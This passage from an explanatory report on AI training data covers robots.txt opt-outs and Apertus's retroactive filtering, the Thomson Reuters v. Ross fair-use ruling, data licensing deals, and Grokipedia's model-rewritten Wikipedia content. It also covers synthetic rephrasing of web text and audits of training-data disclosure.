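Even if every crawler obeys robots.txt, the file doesn't protect two kinds of copy. An author's robots.txt has no effect on copies of an article that other sites have reposted. It also applies only to future visits, and developers still train on old crawls. The text in C4 dates from April 2019, more than four years before OpenAI announced GPTBot, so site owners could not have blocked GPTBot by name when Common Crawl collected the pages.

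### Apertus and the cost of honouring opt-outs

The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre addressed the problem of old crawls in Apertus, a family of openly documented models with up to 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe how they applied new refusals to old text:

1. They ranked the domains in two large web datasets by how much text each supplied, and selected the top million for English and the top million for other languages.
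2. In January 2025 they downloaded the current robots.txt file of every selected domain that was still online.
3. If a file blocked AI crawlers, they removed the blocked content from all their crawls, going back to 2013.
4. If they could not get a file, they kept the text.

This removed about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of those in other languages. The English figure agrees well with *Consent in Crisis*, which found that 5 to 7 percent of three mainly English corpora was restricted in April 2024 and forecast that another 2 to 4 percentage points would be restricted within a year.

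The method does not cover domains below the top million, and its fourth step counts the owner of a dead website as willing to have the text used. It also relies on whoever controls a domain now, who may not be the person who ran it in 2013. Still, it lets owners withdraw text that a crawler took before they knew about AI training, as long as they act before the developer trains the model.

Losing 8 percent of the text probably matters little in quantity, since developers can make up the number of tokens by repeating some of the remaining pages. Apertus trained on 15 trillion tokens after the removals, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that it comes close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests. This shows that a developer can honour opt-outs and still produce a competitive open model. Measuring what the missing text would have added would require comparing Apertus with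 a second model, identical except that its training data included the excluded pages.

The loss is more likely to show up in particular subjects. News sites refuse much more often than shops, so a corpus that respects refusals has less journalism and relatively more advertising copy. The remaining news may also be less reliable. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), cited by Lawenda, found that 60.0 percent of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of misinformation sites. A developer who obeys every file and does nothing else would shift the mixture towards unreliable sources. Filtering out known misinformation sites or licensing some newspapers, as GPT-NL's developers did, would counteract this.

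Requiring active permission would remove far more text than respecting refusals. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) compared two rules for MINT-1T, a large collection of web pages with pictures. Excluding sites that had opted out removed about 2 percent of the collection. Keeping only sites whose robots.txt files were already on record would have removed about 96 percent, mostly because the records did not cover the other sites. *Apertus 1.5* used the first rule, so sites with no robots.txt file on record stayed in.

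## Thomson Reuters v. Ross: public law in private wording

Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to train a search tool on content from Westlaw, a service owned by Thomson Reuters that lawyers use to find court decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware found that Thomson Reuters refused Ross a licence because Ross was a competitor. Ross then trained its tool on material that contractors had built from Westlaw. On September 29, 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled that this was not fair use. It was the first appeals court decision on fair use and AI training.

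In this case the knowledge and the copied text are easy to tell apart. The knowledge was American law, which judges set out in opinions that nobody owns. Ross already had about ten million of these opinions, but it lacked the work of Westlaw's editors, who write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in an opinion. Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes but not in the opinions.

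### How Ross got its training text

Ross hired LegalEase Solutions, which produced about 25,000 training memos with the help of a subcontractor. According to the Third Circuit's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant.

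Suppose an opinion explains over several pages that a landlord has to look for a new tenant when the old one moves out early. Westlaw's headnote might read, "A landlord must make reasonable efforts to relet premises that a tenant has abandoned." A memo writer could turn this into a question by moving "must" to the front. The writer would then need a passage that answered the question, and Westlaw had already linked one to the headnote. The "great" passages were most often the ones Westlaw had linked.

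Ross therefore got from Westlaw both the wording of the questions and the editors' judgement about which passage answered each one. Copyright protects the wording more securely than the judgement, because it does not protect facts, such as the fact that a particular paragraph of an opinion states a rule about landlords.

In its guide, LegalEase told the writers not to simply paste headnotes into their questions, but many questions closely followed the headnotes. On appeal, Ross did not dispute that its contractors had copied headnotes or that it was responsible for what they did. A developer that buys training text from a contractor can evidently take on the contractor's copyright problems.

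The finished tool took a question in ordinary English and returned only passages from judicial opinions. In a court filing, ROSS Intelligence (2025) stressed that the answers contained no Westlaw content.

### Are the headnotes protected?

The district court decided the claims over only 2,243 of the 21,787 disputed headnotes and left the rest for trial, according to the ABA Journal. Those 2,243 came from a batch of 2,830 that Ross's own expert had identified because the memo questions closely resembled them and differed considerably from the judicial opinions. Judge Stephanos Bibas compared the texts and kept the headnotes for which he thought no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. Westlaw has more than 28 million headnotes, so the ruling covers less than 0.01% of them.

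The Third Circuit held that these headnotes were original enough for copyright. Editors had to choose which point of law each headnote would cover and which facts to include, and the court found that these choices showed the minimal "creative spark" the law requires. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's detailed account of the opinion, reports that the court left open whether a headnote that copies a judge's words exactly would qualify, since none of the 2,243 headnotes was an exact copy.

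Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) says that the court got merger wrong. Merger is the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, because owning the wording would amount to owning the idea. The objection has some force here because Westlaw tells its editors to be accurate and concise, to stay within 800 characters where possible and generally to follow the court's language. Under those instructions, two careful editors summarising the rule about landlords would probably write nearly the same sentence.

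However, an opinion may contain dozens of points, and two editors would not necessarily pick the same ones or include the same facts. Bibas's selection of headnotes also helps Thomson Reuters, because he kept those where the memo question followed the editor's wording and departed from the judge's. A memo writer working from the opinion alone would probably not have matched the editor's phrasing so often. Under this ruling, anyone may still state the law, such as the rule that landlords must try to relet, and Ross could have paid lawyers to draft the questions from the opinions it already had.

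### The four fair use factors

In 2023, Bibas largely refused to decide the case without a trial, but in February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters. The Third Circuit agreed with the result but was harder on Ross. The table combines the district court's findings, taken from Englund and Marino's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* (2025), with Brinsa's account of the appeal.

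| Factor | District court, 2025 | Third Circuit, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose and character | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Ross | Ross, slightly |
| Amount copied | Ross | Thomson Reuters |
| Effect on the market | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters |

Ross argued that its purpose differed from Westlaw's because Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, whereas Ross used them only inside the training process. The court accepted that this was "arguably" a slight difference. But Ross used the headnotes to build a product that helps people find the law, which is also what Westlaw uses them for. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial work...* (2026) quotes the conclusion that the use was "minimally transformative at best".

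Ross relied on earlier cases in which courts let software companies copy a program because they had no other way to reach the parts that copyright does not protect. The Third Circuit answered that Ross could have written its questions from the free opinions and had used the headnotes because they were quicker. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote.

This is a setback for Lemley and Casey's theory of fair learning. Ross seems to have wanted only the legal ideas in the headnotes, and its customers never saw the editors' prose. In the Third Circuit's view, wanting only the ideas does not excuse copying when the same ideas are available in text that is free to use.

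The second factor slightly favoured Ross because the headnotes were published and mostly factual. On the third factor, Ross said it had used only about 0.08 percent of Westlaw's headnotes. The district court had found for Ross on this factor because Ross's tool showed none of the headnotes to the public. The Third Circuit concluded that Ross had taken more than it needed, since the judicial opinions were freely available. It also treated each headnote as a complete work.

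On the fourth factor, Thomson Reuters had claimed that Ross was taking Westlaw's subscribers and damaging an emerging market for licences to train AI, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content...*. Bibas accepted the claim about licences. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) criticises him for relying on harm to a "potential market for AI training data". In Brinsa's account, the Third Circuit found market harm because Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. The evidence for this was strong, since Ross had advertised its tool against Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped it would serve as a substitute, and some law firms switched. Lost subscriptions are enough to decide the factor, whether or not anyone sells training licences.

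### How far the ruling reaches

Some press summaries go well beyond the holding. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, says that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market for the data exists or is emerging. Montgomery-Reeves states a much narrower holding, that the headnotes are copyrightable and that the use was not fair because Ross meant to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. Mills also presents the *Bartz* settlement as a benchmark for training on unlicensed material, although Anthropic had won on training and paid to settle claims over its pirated library. TechSpot's article is accurate, but its headline could suggest that the court ruled on editorial work in general.

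Montgomery-Reeves calls the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and notes that Ross's tool was not generative AI, because it created no new expression. She wrote for a three-judge panel, and the press accounts mention no dissent.

Lawyers still expect the reasoning to matter for chatbots. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that they expected litigants to test its reach almost immediately. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rightholders, published a commentary titled *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026).

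The worry is reasonable when it comes to purpose, because the court considered what the product was for, not only the training step. A legal chatbot trained on headnotes would be in much the same position as Ross, even if it wrote its own sentences. A general chatbot is harder to compare, since the same model may summarise lawsuits and plan holidays. General developers have a better argument than Ross did that copying was necessary, because no free collection contains the news and fiction of the past few decades, as the gaps in Common Pile show. But a developer who could have bought a licence may struggle to call unlicensed copying necessary.

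In November 2026 Ross asked all the judges of the Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The court refused on December 2. *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court After Appeals Court Refuses Rehearing* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Ross, which closed its business in 2021, plans to petition the Supreme Court. The justices accept only a small fraction of such petitions.

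### The circularity objection

Even if the Third Circuit did not need a market for training licences to decide the case, other courts may. The objection to counting lost licence fees is that the reasoning goes in a circle:

1. Fair use depends partly on whether the copying harmed the market for the work.
2. The rightholder says it did, because the developer paid no licence fee.
3. But the developer owed a fee only if the copying was not fair use.

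In step 2, the court would be assuming what it has to decide. Chhabria accepted this objection in *Kadrey*, and Alsup also refused to count lost training fees in *Bartz*.

The usual reply comes from the Texaco photocopying case. In 1994 the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit acknowledged the circularity and tried to avoid it by counting only fees from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Journal publishers already sold photocopying licences through a central office, so Texaco had a practical way to pay. On this view, a court may consider fees that buyers already pay, but not a fee that an owner invents for a lawsuit. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity made this kind of argument in a brief in the Ross case, where it claimed that Ross had undermined an established licensing market for training data.

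The reply only partly succeeds, because the law influences whether buyers pay. A developer that fears losing in court may buy a licence as insurance, and its payment then becomes evidence that licences are normal. If courts had declared training fair use in 2020, some of today's deals would not exist. The Second Circuit has also limited its own rule. In 2006 it let a publisher reproduce small images of concert posters in a history of the Grateful Dead without paying, and held that owners cannot claim lost fees for a transformative use merely because they would like to sell licences for it. The weight a court gives the fees therefore depends heavily on what it has already decided about the purpose of the use.

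### What developers pay for

Existing deals help show how much of the market depends on copyright. The table lists some of the largest with known prices. The figures for Reddit, Wiley and Taylor & Francis come from the companies' financial disclosures, and the others from press reports.

| Seller | Buyer | Agreed or announced | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News Corp (*The Wall Street Journal*, *The Times*) | OpenAI | May 2024 | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services |
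| *The New York Times* | Amazon | May 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| Taylor & Francis (academic) | Microsoft and another company | 2024 | More than $75 million in 2024 |
| Wiley (academic) | Unnamed technology companies | 2024 | $44 million from two deals |
| HarperCollins (books) | Reportedly Microsoft | November 2024 | $5,000 a book for three years |
| Reddit | Google and others | January 2024 | $203 million over two to three years |

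Many sellers keep their prices private, including the Associated Press, which made one of the first such deals with OpenAI in 2023.

These prices cover more than permission to train. News Corp's deal also lets OpenAI show its journalism in answers to users, and Amazon can use excerpts from the *Times* in products such as its Alexa assistant. Reddit sells a steady feed of new posts, which is more convenient than crawling the site and keeps working when Reddit blocks a crawler. Academic publishers can supply clean copies of paywalled articles.

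Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, is the clearest example of payment without a need for permission, since Wikipedia's text is openly licensed. Google has paid for Wikimedia's commercial service since 2022, and in January 2026 the foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Perplexity as customers too. They pay for fast, reliable access in a convenient format. So a market for training text could continue even if courts rule that training is fair use, though probably with lower prices and fewer sellers. For the same reason, a court should not treat every payment as proof that the buyer needed a copyright licence.

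Nobody outside the companies knows what share of the training text for the leading commercial models comes from paid licences. Developers do not publish the figure, and outsiders cannot work it out from total spending because the price per word differs so much between a novel and a forum post. In a rare comparison, privately licensed text makes up about 5 percent of GPT-NL's public and licensed tokens combined. That figure is a poor guide to what OpenAI or Google does, because GPT-NL's developers avoid unlicensed web text altogether.

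At the HarperCollins price of $5,000 each, three-year licences for the 482,460 books in the *Bartz* settlement would cost about $2.4 billion, compared with the $1.5 billion Anthropic is paying to settle claims over its past conduct. The largest companies could afford that, but a university could not. An open market might set a lower price for a forgotten textbook than HarperCollins got for the books it selected.

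### Whose consent a licence shows

HarperCollins asked each author for permission and offered to split the $5,000 equally. Academic authors often had no such choice, because they had signed over their copyright or granted very broad rights years earlier, usually in return for publication alone. In 2024 Taylor & Francis authors complained that they had not been told about the Microsoft deal and could not opt out of it, and Wiley confirmed that its authors could not opt out either. Both publishers said that authors would receive royalties under their contracts, but royalties do not let a researcher who objects to the use refuse it.

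Reddit's users keep the copyright in their posts, but the terms of service let Reddit license them to other companies. Someone who spent years answering plumbing questions there gets nothing from the $203 million. Their agreement to the terms is legally valid but weak evidence that they wanted to help train a model, especially if they joined in 2010.

A licence therefore resolves the question of rights better than the question of consent. It also improves the record of origin, since the contract at least identifies the seller and the collection. But if the seller never held the rights it sold, the buyer has the same problem as a developer who relies on a false Creative Commons label.

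### The suits against OpenAI and Microsoft

The largest test of these arguments is in a federal court in Manhattan. The Authors Guild and novelists including John Grisham and George R. R. Martin sued OpenAI in September 2023, and *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a judicial panel combined these and similar cases for pretrial proceedings before Judge Sidney Stein. They were still pending in November 2026.

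Stein must follow the Second Circuit's rulings, including *Texaco*, but not the Third Circuit's. *Texaco* may help the *Times*, which can point to its Amazon contract as evidence of an actual market and price. The *Kadrey* plaintiffs had no comparable evidence. But if Stein finds that training is highly transformative, the ruling on the Grateful Dead posters would give OpenAI a good argument for disregarding the lost fees.

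He may also have to decide which of a chatbot's many uses to compare with the original work. The same training lets ChatGPT explain what happened in yesterday's election and fix a spreadsheet, but only the first use serves much the same purpose as a newspaper. The internal message calling OpenAI's products "largely substitutive" helps the publishers on that use and is irrelevant to the other. Novelists have a weaker comparison, unless they can show that people read a chatbot's stories instead of theirs.

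The suits also cover conduct other than training. The *Times* attached to its complaint examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages of its articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had used manipulative prompts to get them. A court could find the training lawful and still hold OpenAI liable for such outputs. The authors allege that OpenAI downloaded books from Library Genesis, so the New York court could also rule on the point that divided Alsup and Chhabria.

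The losing side would probably appeal to the Second Circuit. If that court disagreed with the Third Circuit about how to judge the purpose of training, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to take up the issue. The parties could also settle first, as Anthropic did, and leave the legal questions undecided.

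## Grok and Grokipedia: rewriting the corpus with a model

On June 21, 2025, Elon Musk announced that his company xAI would use the next version of its model Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain Grok on the result. In the post, which LatestLY reproduced, Musk complained that models trained on "uncorrected data" contained "far too much garbage". Five months earlier, he had said that AI training had exhausted the sum of human knowledge. By planning to add missing information, he partly conceded that the corpus was incomplete.

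Musk also asked users of X, his social network, to send in "divisive facts" for the retraining, meaning statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". xAI had already interfered with Grok's answers, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok*. In February 2025 an employee changed Grok's standing instructions so that it would ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI confirmed this, called the change unauthorised and reversed it.

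The evidence that xAI carried out the plan is thin. In a transparency report for researchers at Stanford, xAI lists "using models to synthetically generate new data" among its methods, beside crawling and licensing. xAI's *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which EU law requires, mentions "internally generated content". Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, notes that xAI reported using all six kinds of source in the European Commission's template, including synthetic data. These phrases could describe a rewritten corpus, but they could equally describe practice problems and sample conversations. Grok 4.6 doesn't settle the matter either, because xAI made it by training Grok 4.5 further rather than starting again on a new corpus, according to the company's *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5 update for Grok 4.6*.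 xAI uses some model-written text, but nobody outside the company can tell whether Grok ever rewrote the bulk of its pretraining corpus.

### Grokipedia and Wikipedia

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes and edits, is the closest thing to the June plan that outsiders can inspect. Michigan Public (2025) traces it to a podcast conference in September 2025, where Musk described how Grok was evaluating information from existing sources. xAI delayed the launch to "purge out the propaganda", as Engadget's *X's Grokipedia is online after it briefly crashed out* reports, and opened the site on October 27, 2025. Musk promised "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". According to *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026), he later said that programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete",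 which amounts to applying the June plan to a single source.

Grokipedia is also a small part of any modern corpus. It had over six million articles by August 2026. Even if they averaged 11,800 words, the length of its articles on heavily edited topics, they would come to about 90 billion tokens, or 0.25 percent of the tokens Alibaba used to train Qwen 3.

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded nearly all of Grokipedia's 885,279 launch articles and compared them with Wikipedia's. (Triedman is also a part-time contractor for Wikimedia's commercial service.) Grokipedia launched with about 12 percent as many articles as English Wikipedia, but xAI had picked popular subjects, and the matching Wikipedia pages drew 69 percent of English Wikipedia's views.

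A notice at the foot of 56 percent of the articles stated that the content came from Wikipedia under its CC BY-SA licence. To measure resemblance to Wikipedia, Triedman and Mantzarlis cut the articles into 250-token passages and used a model to turn each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Passages with matching lists score 1. Articles with the notice averaged 0.90, and those without it 0.77. These scores measure similarity of meaning, not the share of words Grok kept, so two people writing separately about the same power station would probably score fairly high too.

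Word-for-word copies are better evidence. Grokipedia's page on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India repeated Wikipedia's text, including the error "Commissioned on 1996", and had no notice.

Wikipedia's licence allows such copying, even by a competitor, if the copier gives credit and releases any adaptation under the same licence. The copied pages with a notice look legitimate, but the power station page met neither condition. xAI puts articles without the notice under its own terms, which set conditions on commercial use. If Grok wrote such an article afresh from the same facts, xAI owes Wikipedia's volunteers nothing. A close paraphrase is probably an adaptation and should carry the notice. It is unclear how many of the 385,139 articles without a notice were written afresh and how many are close paraphrases.

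Grok seems to have rewritten Wikipedia's stronger articles more often than its weakest ones. In a random sample of 30,000, the articles that Wikipedia's own rating system ranks highest were far more likely than short, unfinished ones to lack the notice, and so presumably to be rewrites. The notice was also missing from 93 percent of the articles on controversial topics. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, likewise found that Grok was more likely to rewrite pages that had many references or recent disputes between editors. Long articles with many references may simply give a model more to work on. Still, if Musk mainly wanted to delete errors, one would expect Grok to have concentrated on the weakest articles, so the pattern fits his complaints about bias better than his complaint about garbage.

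Hadad and colleagues also mapped who does what to whom in articles on politics and conspiracy theories. Grok mostly kept Wikipedia's account of events, but on some topics it used more language of conflict and moral judgement.

### What Grokipedia cites

The first four rows of the table come from *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025). The paper, revised in October 2026, compares 1,000 heavily edited articles as they stood that September. The last two rows are Triedman and Mantzarlis's figures for the launch version.

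| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words per article | 10,201 | 11,785 |
| Citations per 1,000 words | 34.0 | 21.8 |
| Share of citations to news reporting | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Share of citations to academic work | 27% | about 10% |
| Share of citations to sources that Wikipedia's editors call "generally unreliable" | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Share of articles citing a site that Wikipedia blacklists | 0.6% | 5.5% |

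At launch, Grokipedia had looked more academic than Wikipedia, with 19 academic websites among its 100 most-cited, compared with Wikipedia's two. Mehdizadeh and colleagues found the opposite, partly because they classified each cited work rather than the website hosting it. About a tenth of Wikipedia's citations link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive. Many of these books are scholarly, but a count of academic websites misses them. The two studies also examined different articles, almost a year apart.

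Wikipedia's own editors decide which sources to label "unreliable", so an encyclopedia that set out to reject their judgement was bound to do badly on that measure. But Grokipedia also did worse on ratings from outside Wikipedia. The lowest-rated sites, among them the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront, made up three times as large a share of citations in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia, though still only 0.03 percent.

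Grokipedia also cited about a thousand public conversations with Grok. In one, a user asked for "some dirt" on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, and Grokipedia's article about him included a claim from Grok's reply. The citation leads readers to the same model's answer to a hostile question.

### Later changes

Grok apparently rewrote the whole encyclopedia on March 14, 2026. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found that the public log afterwards listed as rejected many corrections that Grok had earlier accepted, even where the corrected text was still in the article. They found no changes after April 24, and each of the roughly 480 pages they compared had the same text in archived copies from before and after that date. Readers kept sending corrections, and 13,002 in the sample were awaiting a decision by August. Updates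 resumed in late September.

Adair, a journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, then checked Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about himself and counted 32 errors, seven of which Grok had invented. A second article merged his life with that of a baseball coach of the same name. Both articles carried the label "fact-checked by Grok". Wikipedia's article on him has 700 words and no errors. One biography is a tiny sample, although few people are better placed to check it. Adair also thought Grokipedia added context that Wikipedia often lacks, and complained that Wikipedia's article contains no criticism of his work.

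### Rephrasing web pages for pretraining

Developers commonly rewrite training text on a smaller scale, but usually to improve its style without changing the facts. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two methods, in which a model rewrites Common Crawl pages either as clear, well-organised prose like Wikipedia's or as questions and answers. Both methods let developers use pages that a quality filter might have thrown out.

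*From Data to Device* (2026), the report on a small, mainly German model called ELMOD, gives the steps and the quantities:

1. Select. The developers took 83.93 billion tokens of text that had scored poorly for educational value.
2. Rewrite. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B rewrote each document in the style of an expert textbook, a children's textbook or a blog, chosen at random.
3. Collect. This produced 73.33 billion tokens, 13 percent fewer than before.
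4. Test. The developers trained one model only on the rewritten text and others on human text of different quality grades.

The model trained on rewritten text did about as well as those trained on the better human text, and clearly better than one trained on poor text. *RePro* (2025), which aims to rephrase pages faithfully, reports that adding rephrased pages to human-written ones raised benchmark scores by 3.7 to 14.5 percent, so a score of 40 would become 41.5 to 45.8.

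Some of that gain could come from knowledge that the rewriting model adds to the text. But *RePro* got comparable results from rewriters with one billion and four billion parameters, and *BeyondWeb* (2025) found that a better rewriter does not reliably produce better training text. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the form of the text.

These benchmarks don't measure what the rewriting left out. The ELMOD developers think it probably dropped repetitive, colloquial and non-educational material. Common Pile is short of everyday writing too. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model rewrote web pages averaging 1,243 tokens as Wikipedia-style articles averaging 708, partly because the researchers capped the length at 1,024. The model also rewrote the same page several times, which adds tokens without adding knowledge. For this reason, the 486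 billion tokens of FinePhrase, a rephrased web dataset from *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), don't add 486 billion tokens of coverage.

### A lighthouse without a source

Suppose a local-history wiki under CC BY-SA contains the sentence "Harrow Point lighthouse opened in 1871, and its first keeper may have been Ann Tully, the only woman to hold the post on that coast." A newspaper article, with all rights reserved, contains the sentence "The old light, a stubborn white thumb against the sea, went dark in 1962."

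A model combines them: "Harrow Point lighthouse operated from 1871 to 1962. Its first keeper was Ann Tully, the only woman to hold the post on that coast." The developer stores this passage with only the label "synthetic".

| | In the two sources | In the stored passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts | Opened 1871, closed 1962 | Both dates survive |
| Doubt | Tully "may have been" the first keeper | Gone, so a guess now reads as a fact |
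| Wording | The wiki's phrase about the only woman, the newspaper's "white thumb" | Only the wiki's phrase survives |
| Attribution | The wiki's contributors, the reporter | None |
| Licence terms | CC BY-SA, all rights reserved | No notice of either |

The newspaper has little claim on the new passage, since nobody owns the date and the article's striking image is gone, although the developer still copied the article to make the passage. The wiki's contributors have a better claim. The ten surviving words may be too few for copyright to protect, but a whole article that followed theirs this closely would probably be an adaptation, and the duty to credit them and keep the licence would still apply. Whoever receives the file can't fulfil that duty because they don't know about it.

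The missing record also makes mistakes permanent. If the light went dark in 1926 and the newspaper swapped two digits, nobody could trace the wrong date back to the newspaper. A developer could avoid most of these problems by storing the source addresses, the licences, the model's name and the prompt beside each passage. Even Grokipedia's one-line footer records the source and the licence after Grok alters the text.

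### Who decides what counts as an error

Musk is right that training text contains many errors, and some, such as "Commissioned on 1996", are clear. Other cases depend on judgement. Wikipedia's article on masculism, a movement for men's rights, cites scholars who consider it anti-feminist or misogynist, while Grokipedia's launch version said the movement's core claims "draw on verifiable statistics rather than ideology alone". xAI used a model, working to the company's instructions, to decide which description needed correcting.

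The model can also get plain facts wrong. Columbia Journalism Review reports that on January 31, 2026, Grok proposed adding to Musk's entry that he had never been mentioned in the Jeffrey Epstein files. This was false, because a batch of the files released the day before mentioned him several times. Being mentioned in the files is not evidence of wrongdoing.

A model that corrects a corpus has mostly learned what is true from that corpus or one like it. It can find contradictions and search the web, but it cannot check a claim in person or add facts that nobody recorded. If one accurate report contradicts a hundred copies of a mistake, the model may delete the accurate report.

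People also learn about the past from the errors in old texts. A nineteenth-century manual that recommends bloodletting is wrong about medicine, but it is evidence of what doctors believed. If a model corrected the manual, the corpus would contain a 2026 model's account of medicine under an old title, and would no longer be simply a human record.

Everyone who compiles a reference work or a training set selects and edits. Britannica's editors decide what deserves an article, Wikipedia's volunteers delete one another's sentences, and developers discard most of the web before training. An objection to Grokipedia merely for editing would apply to all of them. But encyclopedia editors leave their sources intact, so a reader who doubts an article can look them up, and Wikipedia also keeps old versions of its articles and its editors' arguments. Developers who rephrase web pages can likewise keep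 the originals and train on both, as in *RePro*, but the only text Musk's post mentioned for retraining was the corrected version.

So far, Grokipedia has not replaced Wikipedia, which it copied. Mehdizadeh and colleagues cite Leung and Strumpf, who studied 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies and found that pages with a Grokipedia counterpart later received more views and more human edits. Editing increased more where the two versions differed more.

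## Disclosure and tracing: can anyone check what a model was trained on?

Researchers could measure how Grok changed Wikipedia because both encyclopedias are online. For most models, outsiders have only the model itself and the developer's description of its training corpus, and an author usually can't tell from either whether a particular book or web page was included.

### The October 2026 audit

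*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examines what developers had disclosed about pretraining for 41 releases from 17 model families. It uses 24 yes-or-no criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that rates AI companies on openness. The criteria cover where the data came from, how the developer processed it, what it contains and how much computing power training took. A release earned a point for a criterion only if its official documents met all of it. Islam and Zaman used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to extract the evidence and propose scores, then both checked each score. Whoever checked second saw the first's records, so the study can't measure how often the two would have disagreed if they had worked independently.

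The average score was 8.90 out of 24. The 27 open-weight releases, which let people download the finished model but reveal little about how it was made, averaged 5.19. The 14 fully open releases, which also provide training code and data, averaged 16.07. The sample leaves out models that companies offer only as a service, such as ChatGPT and Claude.

The 11-point gap between the two groups partly reflects how Islam and Zaman sorted the releases. They counted a release as fully open if its developer published the code and data, which also earned it points on two criteria. Four other criteria cover licensed text and data from the developer's own users. Nearly all the fully open releases met these and almost none of the open-weight ones did, probably because a developer can meet them by stating that it used no such data, which is easier for a research institute than for Meta. Together, the six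 criteria account for just over half of the gap.

Developers disclosed how much data they had used for 37 of the 41 releases, but they gave an adequate breakdown by language for only two and by domain, meaning subject or type of website, for only three. The strict language criterion requires the share of every language that makes up at least 1 percent of the text, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the developer identified the languages. None of the fully open releases met it, but anyone with enough computing power could count the languages in their published corpora. Outsiders can't do the same for an open-weight model, so they can't check a claim that its corpus is a broad sample of human writing.

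Islam and Zaman also compared 24 pairs of consecutive releases in the same model family. Scores fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. The Chinese developer DeepSeek dropped from 6 to 3 over six releases. AI2's OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but the newer model gained three points and lost three others. A lost point doesn't prove that a developer hid something, since a developer that reused its old corpus without saying so would also lose points.

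### Llama's sources, from names to categories

In February 2023, Meta named the seven sources of training text for its first Llama model and gave the share of each: Common Crawl 67 percent, C4 15 percent, GitHub, Wikipedia and books 4.5 percent each, the research-paper site arXiv 2.5 percent and Stack Exchange 2 percent. C4 also comes from Common Crawl, so a reader could work out that 82 percent of the text came from that one archive.

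That July, Meta's report on Llama 2 described the corpus only as a new mix of publicly available sources. The report on Llama 3.1, a year later, gave percentages again, but by type of content: 50 percent general knowledge, 25 percent mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent multilingual text. These categories don't identify the sources, so "general knowledge" could include text from an encyclopedia or a pirated textbook.

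The three releases scored 10, 6 and 8 overall. Llama 3.1 scored higher than Llama 2 because Meta explained its filtering and hardware in more detail. But on the seven criteria about how Meta acquired its data, the score fell from 2 to 1 to 0, so the higher total doesn't mean that Meta had become more open about its sources.

### The EU template

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a standard form, which it calls a "common minimal baseline". Developers have to report:

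- the amount of each kind of data, in one of three bands, the highest for text being more than 10 trillion tokens;
- the names of large public datasets, with a general description of smaller ones;
- whether they used licensed data, other private datasets, data from their users, or synthetic data;
- the names of their crawlers, the period of collection and the main websites they collected from;
- what they did to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content.

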